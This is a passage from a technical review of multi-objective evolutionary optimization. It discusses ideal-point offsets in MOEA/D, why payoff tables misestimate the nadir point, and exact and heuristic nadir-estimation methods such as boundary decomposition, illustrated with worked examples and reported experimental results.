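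The target-point method of Nagakane and colleagues goes below the ideal point for a different reason. It keeps the weights equal and covers the front by moving the reference point, called a target. Some targets, such as (0.5, −0.5), are worse than the ideal value on one objective, so a formula with absolute differences could penalize a solution for beating its target. To prevent this, the method places all targets on a plane where the m normalized coordinates sum to −(m − 2)/2, and Nagakane and colleagues prove that every minimizer is then weakly Pareto-optimal. The plane passes through the ideal point when there are two objectives, but with ten its center lies 0.4 of the Pareto range below the ideal value on every objective. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of this placement, because they compare complete algorithms that differ in many other ways.

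### Experiments with the reference point in MOEA/D

Ishibuchi, Doi and colleagues (2015), in *Relation between Weight Vectors and Solutions in MOEA/D*, tested offsets on knapsack problems with 500 items and two to six objectives. These problems maximize profit, so they multiplied the best profit found so far by 1, 1.01 or 1.1, which is equivalent in minimization to subtracting an offset of 0, 1% or 10% of that profit. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of solutions dominates, and averaged it over ten runs.

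For the Chebyshev function, the 10% offset raised hypervolume by 5% with two objectives (population 100) and by 13% with six (population 126). With six objectives and a population of 4,368, the gain was 24%. In the plots for two objectives, many weights share the solutions at the ends of the front, as the formula above predicts. The share of distinct nondominated solutions in the smaller population fell from 76% to 48%, but the solutions covered a wider stretch of the front.

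The same experiment on DTLZ2 showed almost no effect. Ishibuchi and colleagues attribute this to the wide spread of the initial solutions. A simpler explanation is that the offsets were close to zero. The true ideal value of every DTLZ2 objective is 0, and multiplying an estimate near zero by 0.9 hardly changes it. The DTLZ2 result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger offsets.

A large offset should help most early in the run, when the estimate is worst, and hinder the search later. Ishibuchi, Doi and Nojima (2016), in *Reference point specification in MOEA/D for multi-objective and many-objective problems*, therefore started with a large offset and reduced it linearly. According to He and colleagues, this version performed much better than the original on knapsack problems. However, that result is for a different scalarization, which penalizes distance from a ray through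 the reference point.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues compared small, large and shrinking offsets in *On the Effect of Reference Point in MOEA/D for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2017). According to He and colleagues, small offsets favored refining regions the population had already found, and large ones favored exploring new regions. Small and large offsets each worked well only on certain problems, while the shrinking offset did well on various types.

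Another estimator in the survey, by Fan and colleagues, reverses the sign of the current estimate, so that 0.3 becomes −0.3. This works if the true ideal value is 0, because the estimate and its negative both approach 0 as the search improves. For the footbridge, it would turn a correct ideal cost of $20,000 into −$20,000. That is $40,000 too low, which is more than the Pareto range, and further search would not correct it.

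Later results give less support to large offsets. Pang, Ishibuchi and Shang (2020), in *Algorithm Configurations of MOEA/D with an Unbounded External Archive*, tried 25 combinations of starting and final offset, each −1, 0, 1, 3 or 5 times the estimated range, on eight test problems, with 31 runs of each. When the final population was the output, using no offset throughout was best or nearly best. A final offset of −1 did badly, as expected, because it puts the reference point at the estimated nadir point and rewards solutions for being close to it.

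The offset mattered much less when the output was selected from an archive of all solutions examined. In one Chebyshev example, starting the offset at 5 and ending at −1 reduced the average distance from the true front to the nearest selected solution by less than 1%, from 0.2316 to 0.2298. But the smallest positive offset tested was a full range, so the experiment did not test whether a small one helps.

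*Decomposition-Based Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm Design under Two Algorithm Frameworks* (Pang, Ishibuchi and Shang, 2020) reports a second experiment, on a finer scale, in which a genetic algorithm tuned MOEA/D separately for 26 test problems. With the final population as output, 17 of the tuned versions measured from the estimated ideal point. Their starting offsets ranged from 0 to 9 with no obvious pattern. Their final offsets were much more consistent. Of the 17, 14 were positive, between 0.001 and 0.1 of the estimated range, although only 5 of the 16 available values were positive. The tuner also adjusted many other settings and judged each configuration on only five runs, so the exact values mean little. Still, the results are some evidence for ending with a small positive offset.

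All these test problems have exact evaluations. If evaluations instead had noise of 0.1 of the range, the running minimum over 100 equally good candidates would already be about 0.25 of the range too low, which is more than the largest final offset the tuner could choose. Subtracting an offset would then increase the error.

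## Why does the payoff table give the wrong nadir point?

The payoff table estimates the nadir point with little extra computation, because it reuses the runs that find the ideal point. After minimizing each objective separately, the user evaluates all the objectives at each resulting solution and puts the values in a square table, with one row per minimization and one column per objective. The diagonal holds the ideal values, and the largest entry in each column is the estimate of that objective's nadir value.

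For the footbridge, minimizing cost gives design A, and minimizing weight can give design C:

| | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize cost (A) | $20,000 | 900 kg |
| Minimize weight (C) | $50,000 | 400 kg |
| Largest value | $50,000 | 900 kg |

Both estimates are correct here. The payoff table method goes back to a 1971 paper by Benayoun and colleagues, and many interactive procedures have used it. *Careful usage of pessimistic values is needed in multiple objectives optimization* (Weistroffer, 1985) warned against it and gave two counterexamples in which the table's values do not bound the Pareto front. The method is still used. *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation* (Zheng and Wang, 2024) cites three papers published between 2017 and 2022 that apply it to the population of an evolutionary algorithm.

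### Two objectives

Even the footbridge table is correct only if the solver returns the right design. C and D both weigh 400 kg, so either one minimizes weight. If the solver returns D, the cost column's largest entry becomes $60,000, and the estimated cost range is $40,000 instead of $30,000.

Lexicographic optimization prevents this. It minimizes one objective, then minimizes the next among the solutions that tie on the first, and so on. In practice, the second step is an ordinary minimization with a constraint that holds the first objective at its best value, so two objectives take four runs instead of two.

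With ties broken this way, the table is exact for two objectives, as Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl prove. Let y be the cheapest of the lightest designs. No design is lighter than y, and none of the same weight costs less, so y is Pareto-optimal. Any design that costs more than y is no lighter, so it is not Pareto-optimal. Therefore y has the highest cost of any Pareto-optimal design, which is the nadir value for cost. The same argument with the objectives swapped gives the nadir weight.

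### Three or more objectives

This proof fails with a third objective. A design can cost more than y and be no lighter, but still be Pareto-optimal because it does better than y on the third objective. Its cost can then exceed every value in the table's cost column.

Deb and Miettinen's *A Review of Nadir Point Estimation Procedures Using Evolutionary Approaches* illustrates this with a small linear problem. The problem is abstract, but it can be read as a production plan. A workshop makes amounts x1, x2 and x3 of three products. It wants to minimize cost, 7x1 + 20x2 + 9x3, and to maximize both sales value, 4x1 + 5x2 + 3x3, and output of the third product, x3. (In the minimization form, value and output have minus signs, and the cost is shifted by 100.) Two resource limits constrain production, 1.5x1 + x2 + 1.6x3 ≤ 9 and x1 + 2x2 + x3 ≤ 10.

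| Plan | Amounts | Cost | Value | Third product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest value | (4, 3, 0) | 88 | 31 | 0 |
| Most of the third product | (0, 0, 5.63) | 50.6 | 16.9 | 5.63 |
| Most expensive Pareto-optimal plan | (0, 3.18, 3.64) | 96.4 | 26.8 | 3.64 |

The first three rows form the payoff table, which gives a nadir cost of 88, while the true value is 96.4. The most expensive Pareto-optimal plan does fairly well on both value and the third product, which costs more than doing as well as possible on either one. The payoff table misses this plan because each of its rows optimizes a single objective. Ties don't contribute to the error, since each of the three minimizations has a single solution. In this problem, the feasible-worst cost of 100, which comes from making five units of the second product and nothing else, is closer to the true nadir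 cost than the table's estimate.

The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a problem could have four solutions with objective values (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (K, 0.5, 0.5), where K is at least 1. Each of the first three is the only minimizer of one objective, so the table estimates every nadir value as 1. But the fourth solution is Pareto-optimal however large K is, because each of the others is worse on the second or third objective. The true nadir value of the first objective is therefore K.

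Sampling the front densely doesn't help if the user then applies the payoff table to the sample. Zheng and Wang spread 225 points over a front made of two joined triangles, with a true nadir point of (1, 1, 1.5). The sample was dense enough to include the critical points, where an objective takes its nadir value. But the critical point for the third objective, (0.9, 0.7, 1.5), isn't the best on any objective, so the table left it out and gave a nadir point of (1, 1, 1).

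### Errors from ties

The table can also overestimate the nadir point. If a minimization has tied solutions, the solver may return one that is only weakly Pareto-optimal, like design D. This error has no general limit either. If D cost $600,000, it would still tie with C for the lowest weight, and the table could give $600,000 as the nadir cost. A table built only from unique minimizers never overestimates, because a unique minimizer is Pareto-optimal and its values can't exceed the nadir values.

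Lexicographic optimization removes overestimates for any number of objectives, because every solution it returns is Pareto-optimal. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl mention an alternative that needs less computation, which adds a small positive multiple of every other objective to the one being minimized. Their example multiple is one divided by the square of the number of objectives, or 1/4 for the footbridge. This is far too large when cost is in dollars and weight is in kilograms. A scores 900 + 5,000 = 5,900 and C scores 400 + 12,500 = 12,900, so "minimizing weight" would return A, the heaviest Pareto-optimal design. Choosing multiples that suit the units requires at least a rough idea of the ranges that the table is supposed to supply.

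Ties can also cause underestimates when all the tied solutions are Pareto-optimal. Deb and colleagues draw a three-objective problem with a triangular front, where each objective reaches its minimum along a whole edge. For example, the front f1 + f2 + f3 = 1 with no objective below 0 has this shape, and its nadir point is (1, 1, 1). A solver might return the middle of each edge, (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives a nadir estimate of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This particular error is harmless for Chebyshev scalarization because it halves all the ranges and leaves their ratios unchanged.

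A bad tie-breaking rule can make the estimate unusable. Suppose the user breaks ties lexicographically, always favoring the lowest-numbered remaining objective. Minimizing f1 and then f2 gives (0, 0, 1), as does minimizing f2 and then f1. Minimizing f3 and then f1 gives (0, 1, 0). The largest value of f1 in this table is 0, the same as its ideal value, so its estimated range is zero and the normalization fails. Rotating the order instead, so that f2 breaks ties on f1, f3 on f2, and f1 on f3, gives the exact nadir point.

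### An estimate that changes the choice

In the network example from Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, where each permitted choice of links is called a spanning tree, both problems occur together. The eight Pareto-optimal trees have the costs (11, 3, 6), (5, 6, 6), (7, 7, 2), (7, 3, 7), (4, 7, 7), (8, 5, 4), (6, 8, 3) and (6, 5, 5), so the nadir point is (11, 8, 7). The payoff table looks like this:

| | First cost | Second cost | Third cost |
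|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the first cost | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Minimize the second cost | 11 or 7 | 3 | 6 or 7 |
| Minimize the third cost | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Largest value | 11 or 7 | 7 | 7 |

Two trees, (11, 3, 6) and (7, 3, 7), tie for the lowest second cost, and both are Pareto-optimal. The estimate is (11, 7, 7) if the solver returns the first and (7, 7, 7) if it returns the second. Both estimates are wrong, because the highest second cost of any Pareto-optimal tree is 8, and it belongs to (6, 8, 3), which doesn't minimize any of the three costs. Trying all six lexicographic orders doesn't find this tree either. They produce only four trees, whose largest values are (11, 7, 7).

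Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl stop at the estimates, but a short calculation shows which tree Chebyshev scalarization would choose with each one. With equal weights, the best score always belongs to one of the two trees compared earlier, (8, 5, 4) or (6, 5, 5), and the other six score worse than the winner.

| Nadir point used | Estimated ranges | Largest shortfall of (8, 5, 4) | Largest shortfall of (6, 5, 5) | Tree chosen |
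|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 8, 7), correct | 7, 5, 5 | 0.57 | 0.60 | (8, 5, 4) |
| (11, 7, 7), payoff table | 7, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.60 | (8, 5, 4) |
| (7, 7, 7), payoff table | 3, 4, 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | (6, 5, 5) |
| (11, 9, 8), feasible-worst | 7, 6, 6 | 0.57 | 0.50 | (6, 5, 5) |

So how the solver breaks a tie, which most users would never see, determines which tree they get. If it returns (11, 3, 6), the error in the second cost is too small to affect the choice, and the correct tree is chosen. If it returns (7, 3, 7), the estimated range of the first cost shrinks from 7 to 3. The first cost then counts more than twice as much as it should, and the choice moves to a tree with a lower first cost.

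The feasible-worst point errs in the opposite direction but leads to the same wrong tree. It gives the correct range for the first cost but overestimates the ranges of the other two, which also gives the first cost too much relative weight. Combining an underestimate with an overestimate, for instance by averaging the two points, may therefore still lead to the wrong choice.

The loss is small here because the two trees score almost the same on the correct scale. The score of 1.33 is still a useful warning sign, because only a dominated solution could score above 1 with the true nadir point. Anyone who knows that (8, 5, 4) is Pareto-optimal can therefore tell that the estimate of 7 for the first cost is too low. The preprint later appeared as a journal article, *Computation of ideal and Nadir values and implications for their use in MCDM methods* (2003).

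### How often the table is wrong

These examples show that the table can fail, but their designers may have looked for problems where it does. Isermann and Steuer (1988), in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values*, measured how often it fails on linear problems. In a linear problem, every objective takes its nadir value at a corner of the feasible region. They used a program to list all the Pareto-optimal corners, which they call efficient extreme points, so they could compare each table with the exact nadir values.

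The first example has four objectives, seven variables and 25 efficient extreme points. The original is a maximization problem, so the signs below are reversed to match minimization.

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal value | −49.17 | −44.25 | −25.50 | −59.60 |
| True nadir value | −3.50 | 35.15 | 28.70 | 4.27 |
| Payoff table, ties left to the solver | 25.50 | 12.75 | 25.50 | 0.00 |
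| Payoff table, ties broken lexicographically | −6.67 | 12.75 | 25.50 | −1.62 |

When the solver was left to break ties, two of the four minimizations returned dominated solutions. One had an f1 value of 25.50, compared with a true nadir value of −3.50, which made the estimated range of f1 63% too wide. The other three nadir estimates were too low, and 6 of the 25 efficient extreme points fell outside the table's ranges.

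Isermann and Steuer then broke the ties lexicographically, rotating the order of the objectives. The number of points outside the ranges rose from 6 to 12, and they concluded that the difficulties had become worse. Their conclusion is right if the table is meant to bound the front. An overestimate excludes no points, so replacing the overestimate of f1 with a slight underestimate can only increase the number outside.

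However, breaking the ties clearly improved normalization. The estimated range of f1 went from 163% of its true value to 93%, while the range of f4 became only slightly less accurate. The objective range error, which Tanabe uses to measure how unevenly the estimated ranges depart from the true ones, fell from 0.35 to 0.09. So a user of Chebyshev scalarization should break ties even though more of the front then lies outside the estimated ranges.

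The main experiments used random problems, ten for each setting. Isermann and Steuer measure the table's error with the hidden percentage, the share of an objective's true Pareto range that lies beyond the table's estimate. If a is the ideal value, b the true nadir value and c the table's estimate, the hidden percentage is (b − c) / (b − a), expressed as a percentage. In the production example it is (96.4 − 88) / 96.4, or about 9%.

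The results below are for problems with ten variables, ten constraints, and objective coefficients drawn from the integers between −10 and 20. The average hidden share includes the ranges that are correct in the payoff table, which count as zero. The last column takes the worst objective in each problem and averages over the ten problems.

| Objectives | Ranges that were wrong | Average hidden share | Average of the largest hidden share |
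|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 35% |
| 7 | 83% | 12% | 33% |

These percentages correspond to 10 wrong ranges out of 30 with three objectives, 37 out of 50 with five and 58 out of 70 with seven. The increase from three objectives to five is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The increase from five to seven could easily be chance, especially since ranges from the same problem are not independent. It is safer to conclude that the table is usually wrong with five or more objectives than that it keeps getting worse as objectives are added.

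If an objective's hidden share is 35%, its estimated range is 65% of the true one, which multiplies its effective weight by about 1.5. But only the ratios between ranges affect the choice, and the other objectives usually have hidden shares too. Isermann and Steuer report individual values for one setting with five objectives, where the hidden shares in the first problem are 27%, 48%, 13%, 0% and 20%. On a front where five objectives sum to 1, these errors would cause a noticeable but not disastrous distortion, moving the second objective from 0.20 to 0.13 and the fourth from 0.20 to 0.25.

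All the errors printed for that setting are underestimates, so they come from critical points missing from the table, not from dominated solutions. A few points can cause a large error. In the tenth problem, only two of the 44 efficient extreme points lie beyond the table's estimate for the second objective, but they account for 51% of that objective's range.

The table's ranges were wrong more often on larger problems. With four objectives, going from 8 variables and 8 constraints to 24 of each raised the share of wrong ranges from 48% to 88% and the average hidden share from 8% to 14%. The proportion of efficient extreme points outside the estimated ranges fell from 18% to 2.5%, which Isermann and Steuer call the only partially encouraging result. This helps normalization little, because a single critical point determines the range. *A Heuristic for Estimating Nadir Criterion Values in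 Multiple Objective Linear Programming* (1997), which Steuer wrote with Korhonen and Salo, repeats the warning for problems with more than a small number of extreme points and proposes a better estimator.

Random problems like these can show that the table fails even on problems that weren't designed to break it, but not how often it fails in applications. Isermann and Steuer drew the coefficients independently, whereas the objectives in a real problem are often related, which seems to make the table more accurate. When all the objective coefficients were between 0 and 20, so that the objectives largely favored increasing the same variables, the average hidden share with five objectives fell from 16% to 8%, though 56% of the ranges were still wrong. The problems were also all linear, and they had to be small enough for a 1980s computer to list every efficient extreme point. The hidden shares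 could be larger or smaller on curved fronts, and these experiments don't indicate which.

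## Which methods find the nadir point, and how accurate are they?

A payoff table can miss a nadir value because it contains only solutions that are best on some objective. A reliable method has to maximize an objective over the whole Pareto set (all Pareto-optimal solutions). This is harder than ordinary maximization because the set has no simple description and is usually not convex, so a solution halfway between two Pareto-optimal ones may be dominated. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl note that this happens even when all objectives and constraints are linear.

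One of their linear examples minimizes −x1 − 2x2, −x1 + 2x3 and x1 − x3 over three nonnegative variables, subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 + x3 ≤ 4. Its Pareto set consists of two line segments, one from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and the other from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 5). The midpoint between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 5) is (0.5, 0.5, 2.5), with objective values (−1.5, 4.5, −2). The solution (0, 1, 2), with objective values (−2, 4, −2), dominates this midpoint.

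The shape of the set can also make the nadir value hard to find by local search. The first objective reaches its nadir value of −1 at (1, 0, 0), but it equals −2 everywhere on the second segment. A search that starts at (0, 1, 5) and moves along the Pareto set in small steps finds no increase in this objective until it has crossed the whole segment.

For linear problems, Isermann and Steuer proposed three exact methods. The first lists every Pareto-optimal corner of the feasible region and takes the worst value of each objective. They used this method to check their payoff tables. The second solves a single program with roughly twice as many rows and columns as the original and highly nonlinear constraints. The third moves between Pareto-optimal corners along Pareto-optimal edges, which connect all of these corners. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl consider the third method the best of them but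 still not especially efficient.

### Leaving out one objective

Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl's own method also applies to nonlinear problems. It relies on the fact that a Pareto-optimal solution with the worst value of some objective is still Pareto-optimal when that objective is left out. For example, the most expensive Pareto-optimal bridge is still Pareto-optimal for a buyer who ignores cost.

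To see why, let z be the most expensive Pareto-optimal solution, and suppose that other solutions dominate it when cost is ignored. Pick one of these, x, that is Pareto-optimal on the remaining objectives, and take the cheapest if several tie on all of them. No solution dominates x even when cost is included, so x is Pareto-optimal. But x must cost more than z, because otherwise it would dominate z. This contradicts the choice of z as the most expensive Pareto-optimal solution.

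With three objectives, the algorithm leaves out each objective in turn and finds all Pareto-optimal solutions for the other two. It then computes the omitted objective for each solution, deletes dominated solutions and takes the largest value of each objective. In the earlier network example, the tree with costs (6, 8, 3) has costs (6, 3) when the second is left out, and no other tree dominates it. The algorithm therefore finds the correct second nadir value of 8, which the payoff table missed.

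The deletion step matters when solutions tie. In a second network example, trees with costs (7, 8, 4) and (10, 8, 4) tie when the first cost is left out. Keeping both would raise the first nadir value from 7 to 10.

Filling in the omitted objective is also essential. Without this step, combining the nadir points of the two-objective problems gives (7, 7, 7) in the first network instead of the correct (11, 8, 7).

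The amount of computation depends on how hard the smaller problems are. For a linear problem with three objectives, each can be solved with a single parametric linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of two objectives for every weight between 0 and 1. For most combinatorial problems, such as choosing links in a network, the algorithms available in 2000 could list all Pareto-optimal solutions only when there were two objectives. The method also doesn't always save much computation. In the second network, it generates seven of the nine Pareto-optimal trees.

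With four objectives, the theorem requires solving four three-objective problems. Deb and Miettinen describe the method as solving the problem for every pair of objectives, which is equivalent only when there are three objectives. For example, suppose the solutions are (0, 0.4, 0.4, 1), (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4), (1, 1, 0.4, 0.4) and (K, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where K is greater than 1. The last solution is Pareto-optimal, but for any pair of objectives, another solution beats it on both. Solving every pair would therefore give a nadir value of 1 for the first objective, when the true value is K, which can be arbitrarily large.

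### Exact methods for discrete problems

Later exact methods avoid listing all Pareto-optimal solutions of the smaller problems. *Computing the nadir point for multiobjective discrete optimization problems* (Kirlik and Sayın, 2015) covers problems with discrete choices, such as assignments or routes. Its method leaves out one of the p objectives, minimizes another, puts upper limits on the remaining p − 2 and searches all relevant combinations of limits. After each minimization, a second optimization rules out tied solutions that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

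With three objectives, only one limit varies. To find the second nadir value in the first network, we can minimize the first cost while limiting the third to at most 7, 6, 4 and 2 in turn. This gives trees with costs (4, 7, 7), (5, 6, 6), (6, 8, 3) and (7, 7, 2). The largest second cost is 8, which is the correct nadir value. Each additional objective adds another limit to vary, so the search grows quickly.

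The method in Köksalan and Lokman (2015), *Finding nadir points in multi-objective integer programs*, requires integer variables and integer parameters. With integer values, "strictly better" means "better by at least one", which is easy to write as a constraint. Each round solves two optimization problems in sequence and uses the solution of the second to add variables and constraints to the first, so the first problem keeps growing.

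A variant of this method computes only bounds on each nadir value, to an accuracy the user chooses. These bounds may be enough for Chebyshev scalarization. In the footbridge example, an engineer who knows that the nadir weight lies between 800 kg and 1,000 kg doesn't need to narrow the range further, because every value in it leads to design B.

In *On Nadir Points of Multiobjective Integer Programming Problems*, Özpeynirci (2017) tries to reduce the number of rounds by dividing the search space into regions and applying Köksalan and Lokman's method within each.

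### Heuristics that search for extreme solutions

Practitioners rely on heuristics for continuous nonlinear problems, because the Pareto set is usually infinite and exact solvers may not exist. Heuristics can also be attractive for linear problems, where exact methods can be slow. Korhonen, Salo and Steuer proposed a heuristic in 1997 that moves a reference point along a line in objective space, called a reference direction, and repeatedly solves a scalarized problem to trace a path across the Pareto front. The path can lead toward worse values of a chosen objective, but it is not guaranteed to end at the worst one.

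Evolutionary approaches have gradually narrowed their search. According to Deb and Miettinen's review, early versions cover the whole front, later ones cover only its edges by optimizing pairs of objectives, and recent ones look only for extreme solutions. Deb, Miettinen and Chaudhuri developed a hybrid of the last kind, which uses an evolutionary search for extreme solutions and then improves them by local search.

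The version in the review uses a two-level local search. The inner level minimizes an augmented achievement scalarizing function for a given reference point and set of weights, which produces a Pareto-optimal solution. The outer level changes the reference point and weights to make the chosen objective as bad as possible at the resulting solution.

The review compares these approaches on the production problem from the previous section, where the true nadir cost is 96.4. The errors below are percentages of the Pareto range.

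| Method | Evaluations | Estimated nadir cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 60 | 88.0 | 8.7% |
| Evolutionary search of the whole front | 120,000 | 94.9 | 1.5% |
| Evolutionary search of the edges | 360,000 | 95.6 | 0.8% |
| Hybrid search for extreme solutions | 6,904 | 96.4 | 0% |

The third estimate's error is under 1% of the Pareto range, which is the scale that matters for normalization. Deb and Miettinen report the error as 20% because they calculate it from costs shifted by 100, which makes the true value −3.64 and the estimate −4.36.

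The hybrid is clearly more efficient here, though its reported count may be too low. The review reports only 204 evaluations for a two-level search over six outer variables. That figure probably counts only the outer steps, since each one requires a full inner optimization. Even so, the inner optimizations would need a great many evaluations to bring the total to 120,000.

The test problems are also fairly easy. The hybrid finds the exact nadir point (5, 4.6, −14.25) on a nonlinear problem where the payoff table gives 2.2 for the second objective, an error of 31% of the range. But maximizing each objective separately gives the same three values in 48 evaluations, because the feasible-worst point coincides with the nadir point. On the other two problems, the feasible-worst point is off by less than 4% of any objective's range. These results are little evidence of how the hybrid performs on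 problems where dominated solutions are much worse than Pareto-optimal ones.

### Boundary decomposition

Zheng and Wang combine the idea of leaving out an objective with Chebyshev scalarization. Their method, boundary decomposition, treats each nadir value as a problem with two levels. To find the nadir value of objective i, it gives that objective a weight of zero and the others nonnegative weights. With all m objectives normalized and their ideal values at 0, the inner problem is:

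minimize over x the maximum over j ≠ i of w_j ((1 − α) f_j(x) + α f̄(x))

Here f̄(x) is the average of all m normalized objectives, and α is a small positive number. The outer problem is to find the weights whose inner solution has the highest value of objective i.

The four solutions (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (K, 0.5, 0.5), on which the payoff table fails, show how the inner and outer levels work together. This example uses K = 10 and leaves out α and the normalization. Suppose the search for the first nadir value starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the second and third objectives. The inner scores are then 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.45, so the inner problem returns (1, 0, 1), where the first objective is 1. If the outer search moves to weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the scores become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the inner problem returns (10, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the correct nadir value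 of 10.

Such weights normally exist because a critical point for objective i is Pareto-optimal on the remaining objectives, and Chebyshev scalarization can reach any such solution. The average f̄ breaks ties. Without it, two solutions that differ only on objective i would have the same score, and the outer search would favor the dominated one because its value on objective i is higher.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so the outer search has m − 2 free parameters. For three objectives, that is one parameter, compared with six in Deb and Miettinen's local search. For two objectives, no outer search is needed, and each nadir value takes a single optimization.

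The user sets α indirectly by choosing a trade-off limit μ, the largest increase in one objective that they would accept for a one-unit decrease in another. Zheng and Wang then set:

α = m / ((m − 1)μ + m)

With three objectives and μ = 100, for example, α is about 0.015.

### What the guarantee requires

Zheng and Wang prove that solving both levels exactly gives the nadir point if the reference point is not too high (the true ideal point qualifies) and each objective has a critical point whose trade-off M is finite and no greater than μ. For each other feasible solution, the critical point's largest disadvantage is divided by its largest advantage, and M is the highest of these ratios. At (10, 0.5, 0.5), the highest ratio comes from (0, 1, 1), which is better by 10 on the first objective and worse by 0.5 on each of the others, so M is 10/0.5 = 20.

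In practice, the hardest requirement to meet is solving both levels exactly. For continuous problems, Zheng and Wang use evolutionary algorithms at both levels and acknowledge that this version might not get close to the nadir point in the time available. A poor inner solution is especially risky because the outer search looks for high values. If the inner search stops at a dominated solution with a very bad value of objective i, the outer search may take that value for the nadir value. The program partly addresses this by devoting more of its last round to the best weights found so far.

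### Tests on continuous problems

Zheng and Wang tested boundary decomposition on 28 instances with three, five or eight objectives, running each algorithm 30 times on each instance. Each run used 180,000 evaluations on instances with three objectives, 300,000 on those with five and 480,000 on those with eight. They set μ to 100.

Their error measure is the square root of Tanabe's nadir error, which is the sum of the squared errors, with each error expressed as a fraction of that objective's true Pareto range. If one estimate is off by 20% of its range and the others are correct, their measure is 0.2.

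The main comparisons are with ECR-NSGA-II, which takes the worst values in an evolutionary population, and DNPE, which solves one fixed scalarized problem per objective. An appendix adds other heuristics, including a payoff table applied to an evolutionary population. The results table shows average errors on selected instances.

| Problem | Objectives | ECR-NSGA-II | DNPE | Payoff table | Boundary decomposition |
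|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN1 | 3 | 2.23 | 0.203 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TN1 | 8 | 12.7 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| TN2 | 3 | 1.46 | 0.223 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| DTLZ2 | 5 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 1.67 | 0.000 |
| ML-DMP | 3 | 80.8 | 0.007 | 1.21 | 0.016 |
| ML-DMP | 5 | 85.1 | 0.561 | 12.9 | 0.040 |
| RE3-4-7 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.545 | 0.148 | 0.079 |

With eight objectives, an error of 12.7 would result if every nadir estimate were off by 4.5 Pareto ranges. Zheng and Wang attribute ECR-NSGA-II's poor results to dominance-resistant solutions, which are very bad on some objective but hard to eliminate. DNPE's error on the same problem is only 0.168, about what would result if it estimated the second nadir value as 1.0 instead of 1.2 and got the others right.

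Boundary decomposition did significantly better than ECR-NSGA-II on 27 instances and better than DNPE on 26. DNPE did better on the other two, although on one of these, CRE5-3-1, the errors differ by less than a millionth. CRE5-3-1 is a real-world problem whose true front is unknown. All the more accurate methods have an error of about 0.19 on it, so the reference value may be wrong.

The payoff table did better than boundary decomposition on 9 instances, worse on 16 and about the same on 3. It is exact on TN1, where the critical points are also the best solutions on other objectives. On TN2 it misses the critical point of the third objective and has an error of 0.333. Its average rank was still second among the nine methods compared in the appendix. But its errors range from zero to 12.9, and a user who doesn't know the Pareto front can't tell how large the error will be.

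Zheng and Wang designed 12 of the 28 instances themselves, with critical points that are hard for existing heuristics to find. On ten of the other 16, DNPE's error is at most about 0.02, so boundary decomposition can improve on that only slightly. On five, DNPE's errors are between 0.23 and 0.77, while boundary decomposition's are below 0.08. In a broader test on 56 instances from standard collections, DNPE did better than boundary decomposition on seven, and ECR-NSGA-II did better than it on six. Most of these gaps were small, but on the eight-objective problem MaF2, boundary decomposition had an error of 0.195 and DNPE's was almost zero.

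The evidence therefore supports boundary decomposition as the safest of these methods when the shape of the front is unknown, provided that evaluations are fast. On the eight-objective TN1 problem, boundary decomposition took 77 seconds, compared with 31 for ECR-NSGA-II and 21 for DNPE. If each evaluation were a one-minute simulation, 180,000 evaluations would take 125 days to run one at a time.

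### An exact version for discrete problems

*Boundary Decomposition for Finding Nadir Objective Vector in Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization* (Zheng and Wang, 2025) replaces both evolutionary searches with exact ones. An exact solver handles the inner problem. The outer search divides the space of possible objective values into rectangles and discards those that can't improve the estimate. Before solving the inner problem for a rectangle, it checks for feasible solutions there, dominated or not, that are worse on objective i than the current estimate, and discards the rectangle if there are none. The search ends when no rectangles remain, which takes finitely many steps if the Pareto front is finite.

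For integer objectives, we can choose a μ that is certainly large enough. After normalization by the feasible ranges, no solution can beat another by more than 1 on any objective. Any disadvantage is at least one original unit, which normalizes to 1 divided by that objective's feasible range. M therefore can't exceed the largest feasible range in original units, so the experiments' μ of one million is large enough whenever every objective spans less than a million units. But the average that breaks ties in the inner problem then has a weight of only about one in a million, so the solver has to be very precise.

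The experiments used 720 random instances of assignment, knapsack, integer linear and shortest-path problems, with a one-hour time limit per objective. The table shows how often each method exceeded the limit.

| Method | 3 or 4 objectives (480 instances) | 5 objectives (240 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirlik and Sayın | 10 | 195 |
| Köksalan and Lokman | 3 | 138 |
| Özpeynirci | 98 | 240 |
| Boundary decomposition | 0 | 3 |

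With three or four objectives, Köksalan and Lokman's method is also practical. Across all 24 instance groups, it was significantly faster than boundary decomposition in two and about equally fast in six. On three-objective knapsack problems with 240 items, the median times were 158 seconds for boundary decomposition, 245 for Köksalan and Lokman, 392 for Özpeynirci and 4,000 for Kirlik and Sayın. Zheng and Wang ran all four methods in MATLAB with the same solver, so the gaps might be smaller with other implementations.

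Even boundary decomposition, the fastest method, slows down sharply as objectives are added. On problems of the same size, its median time was 6 to 31 times as long with five objectives as with four. For assignment problems with 15 workers and 15 tasks, the median rose from under 3 minutes to about 85 minutes.

### How the trade-off limit changes the target

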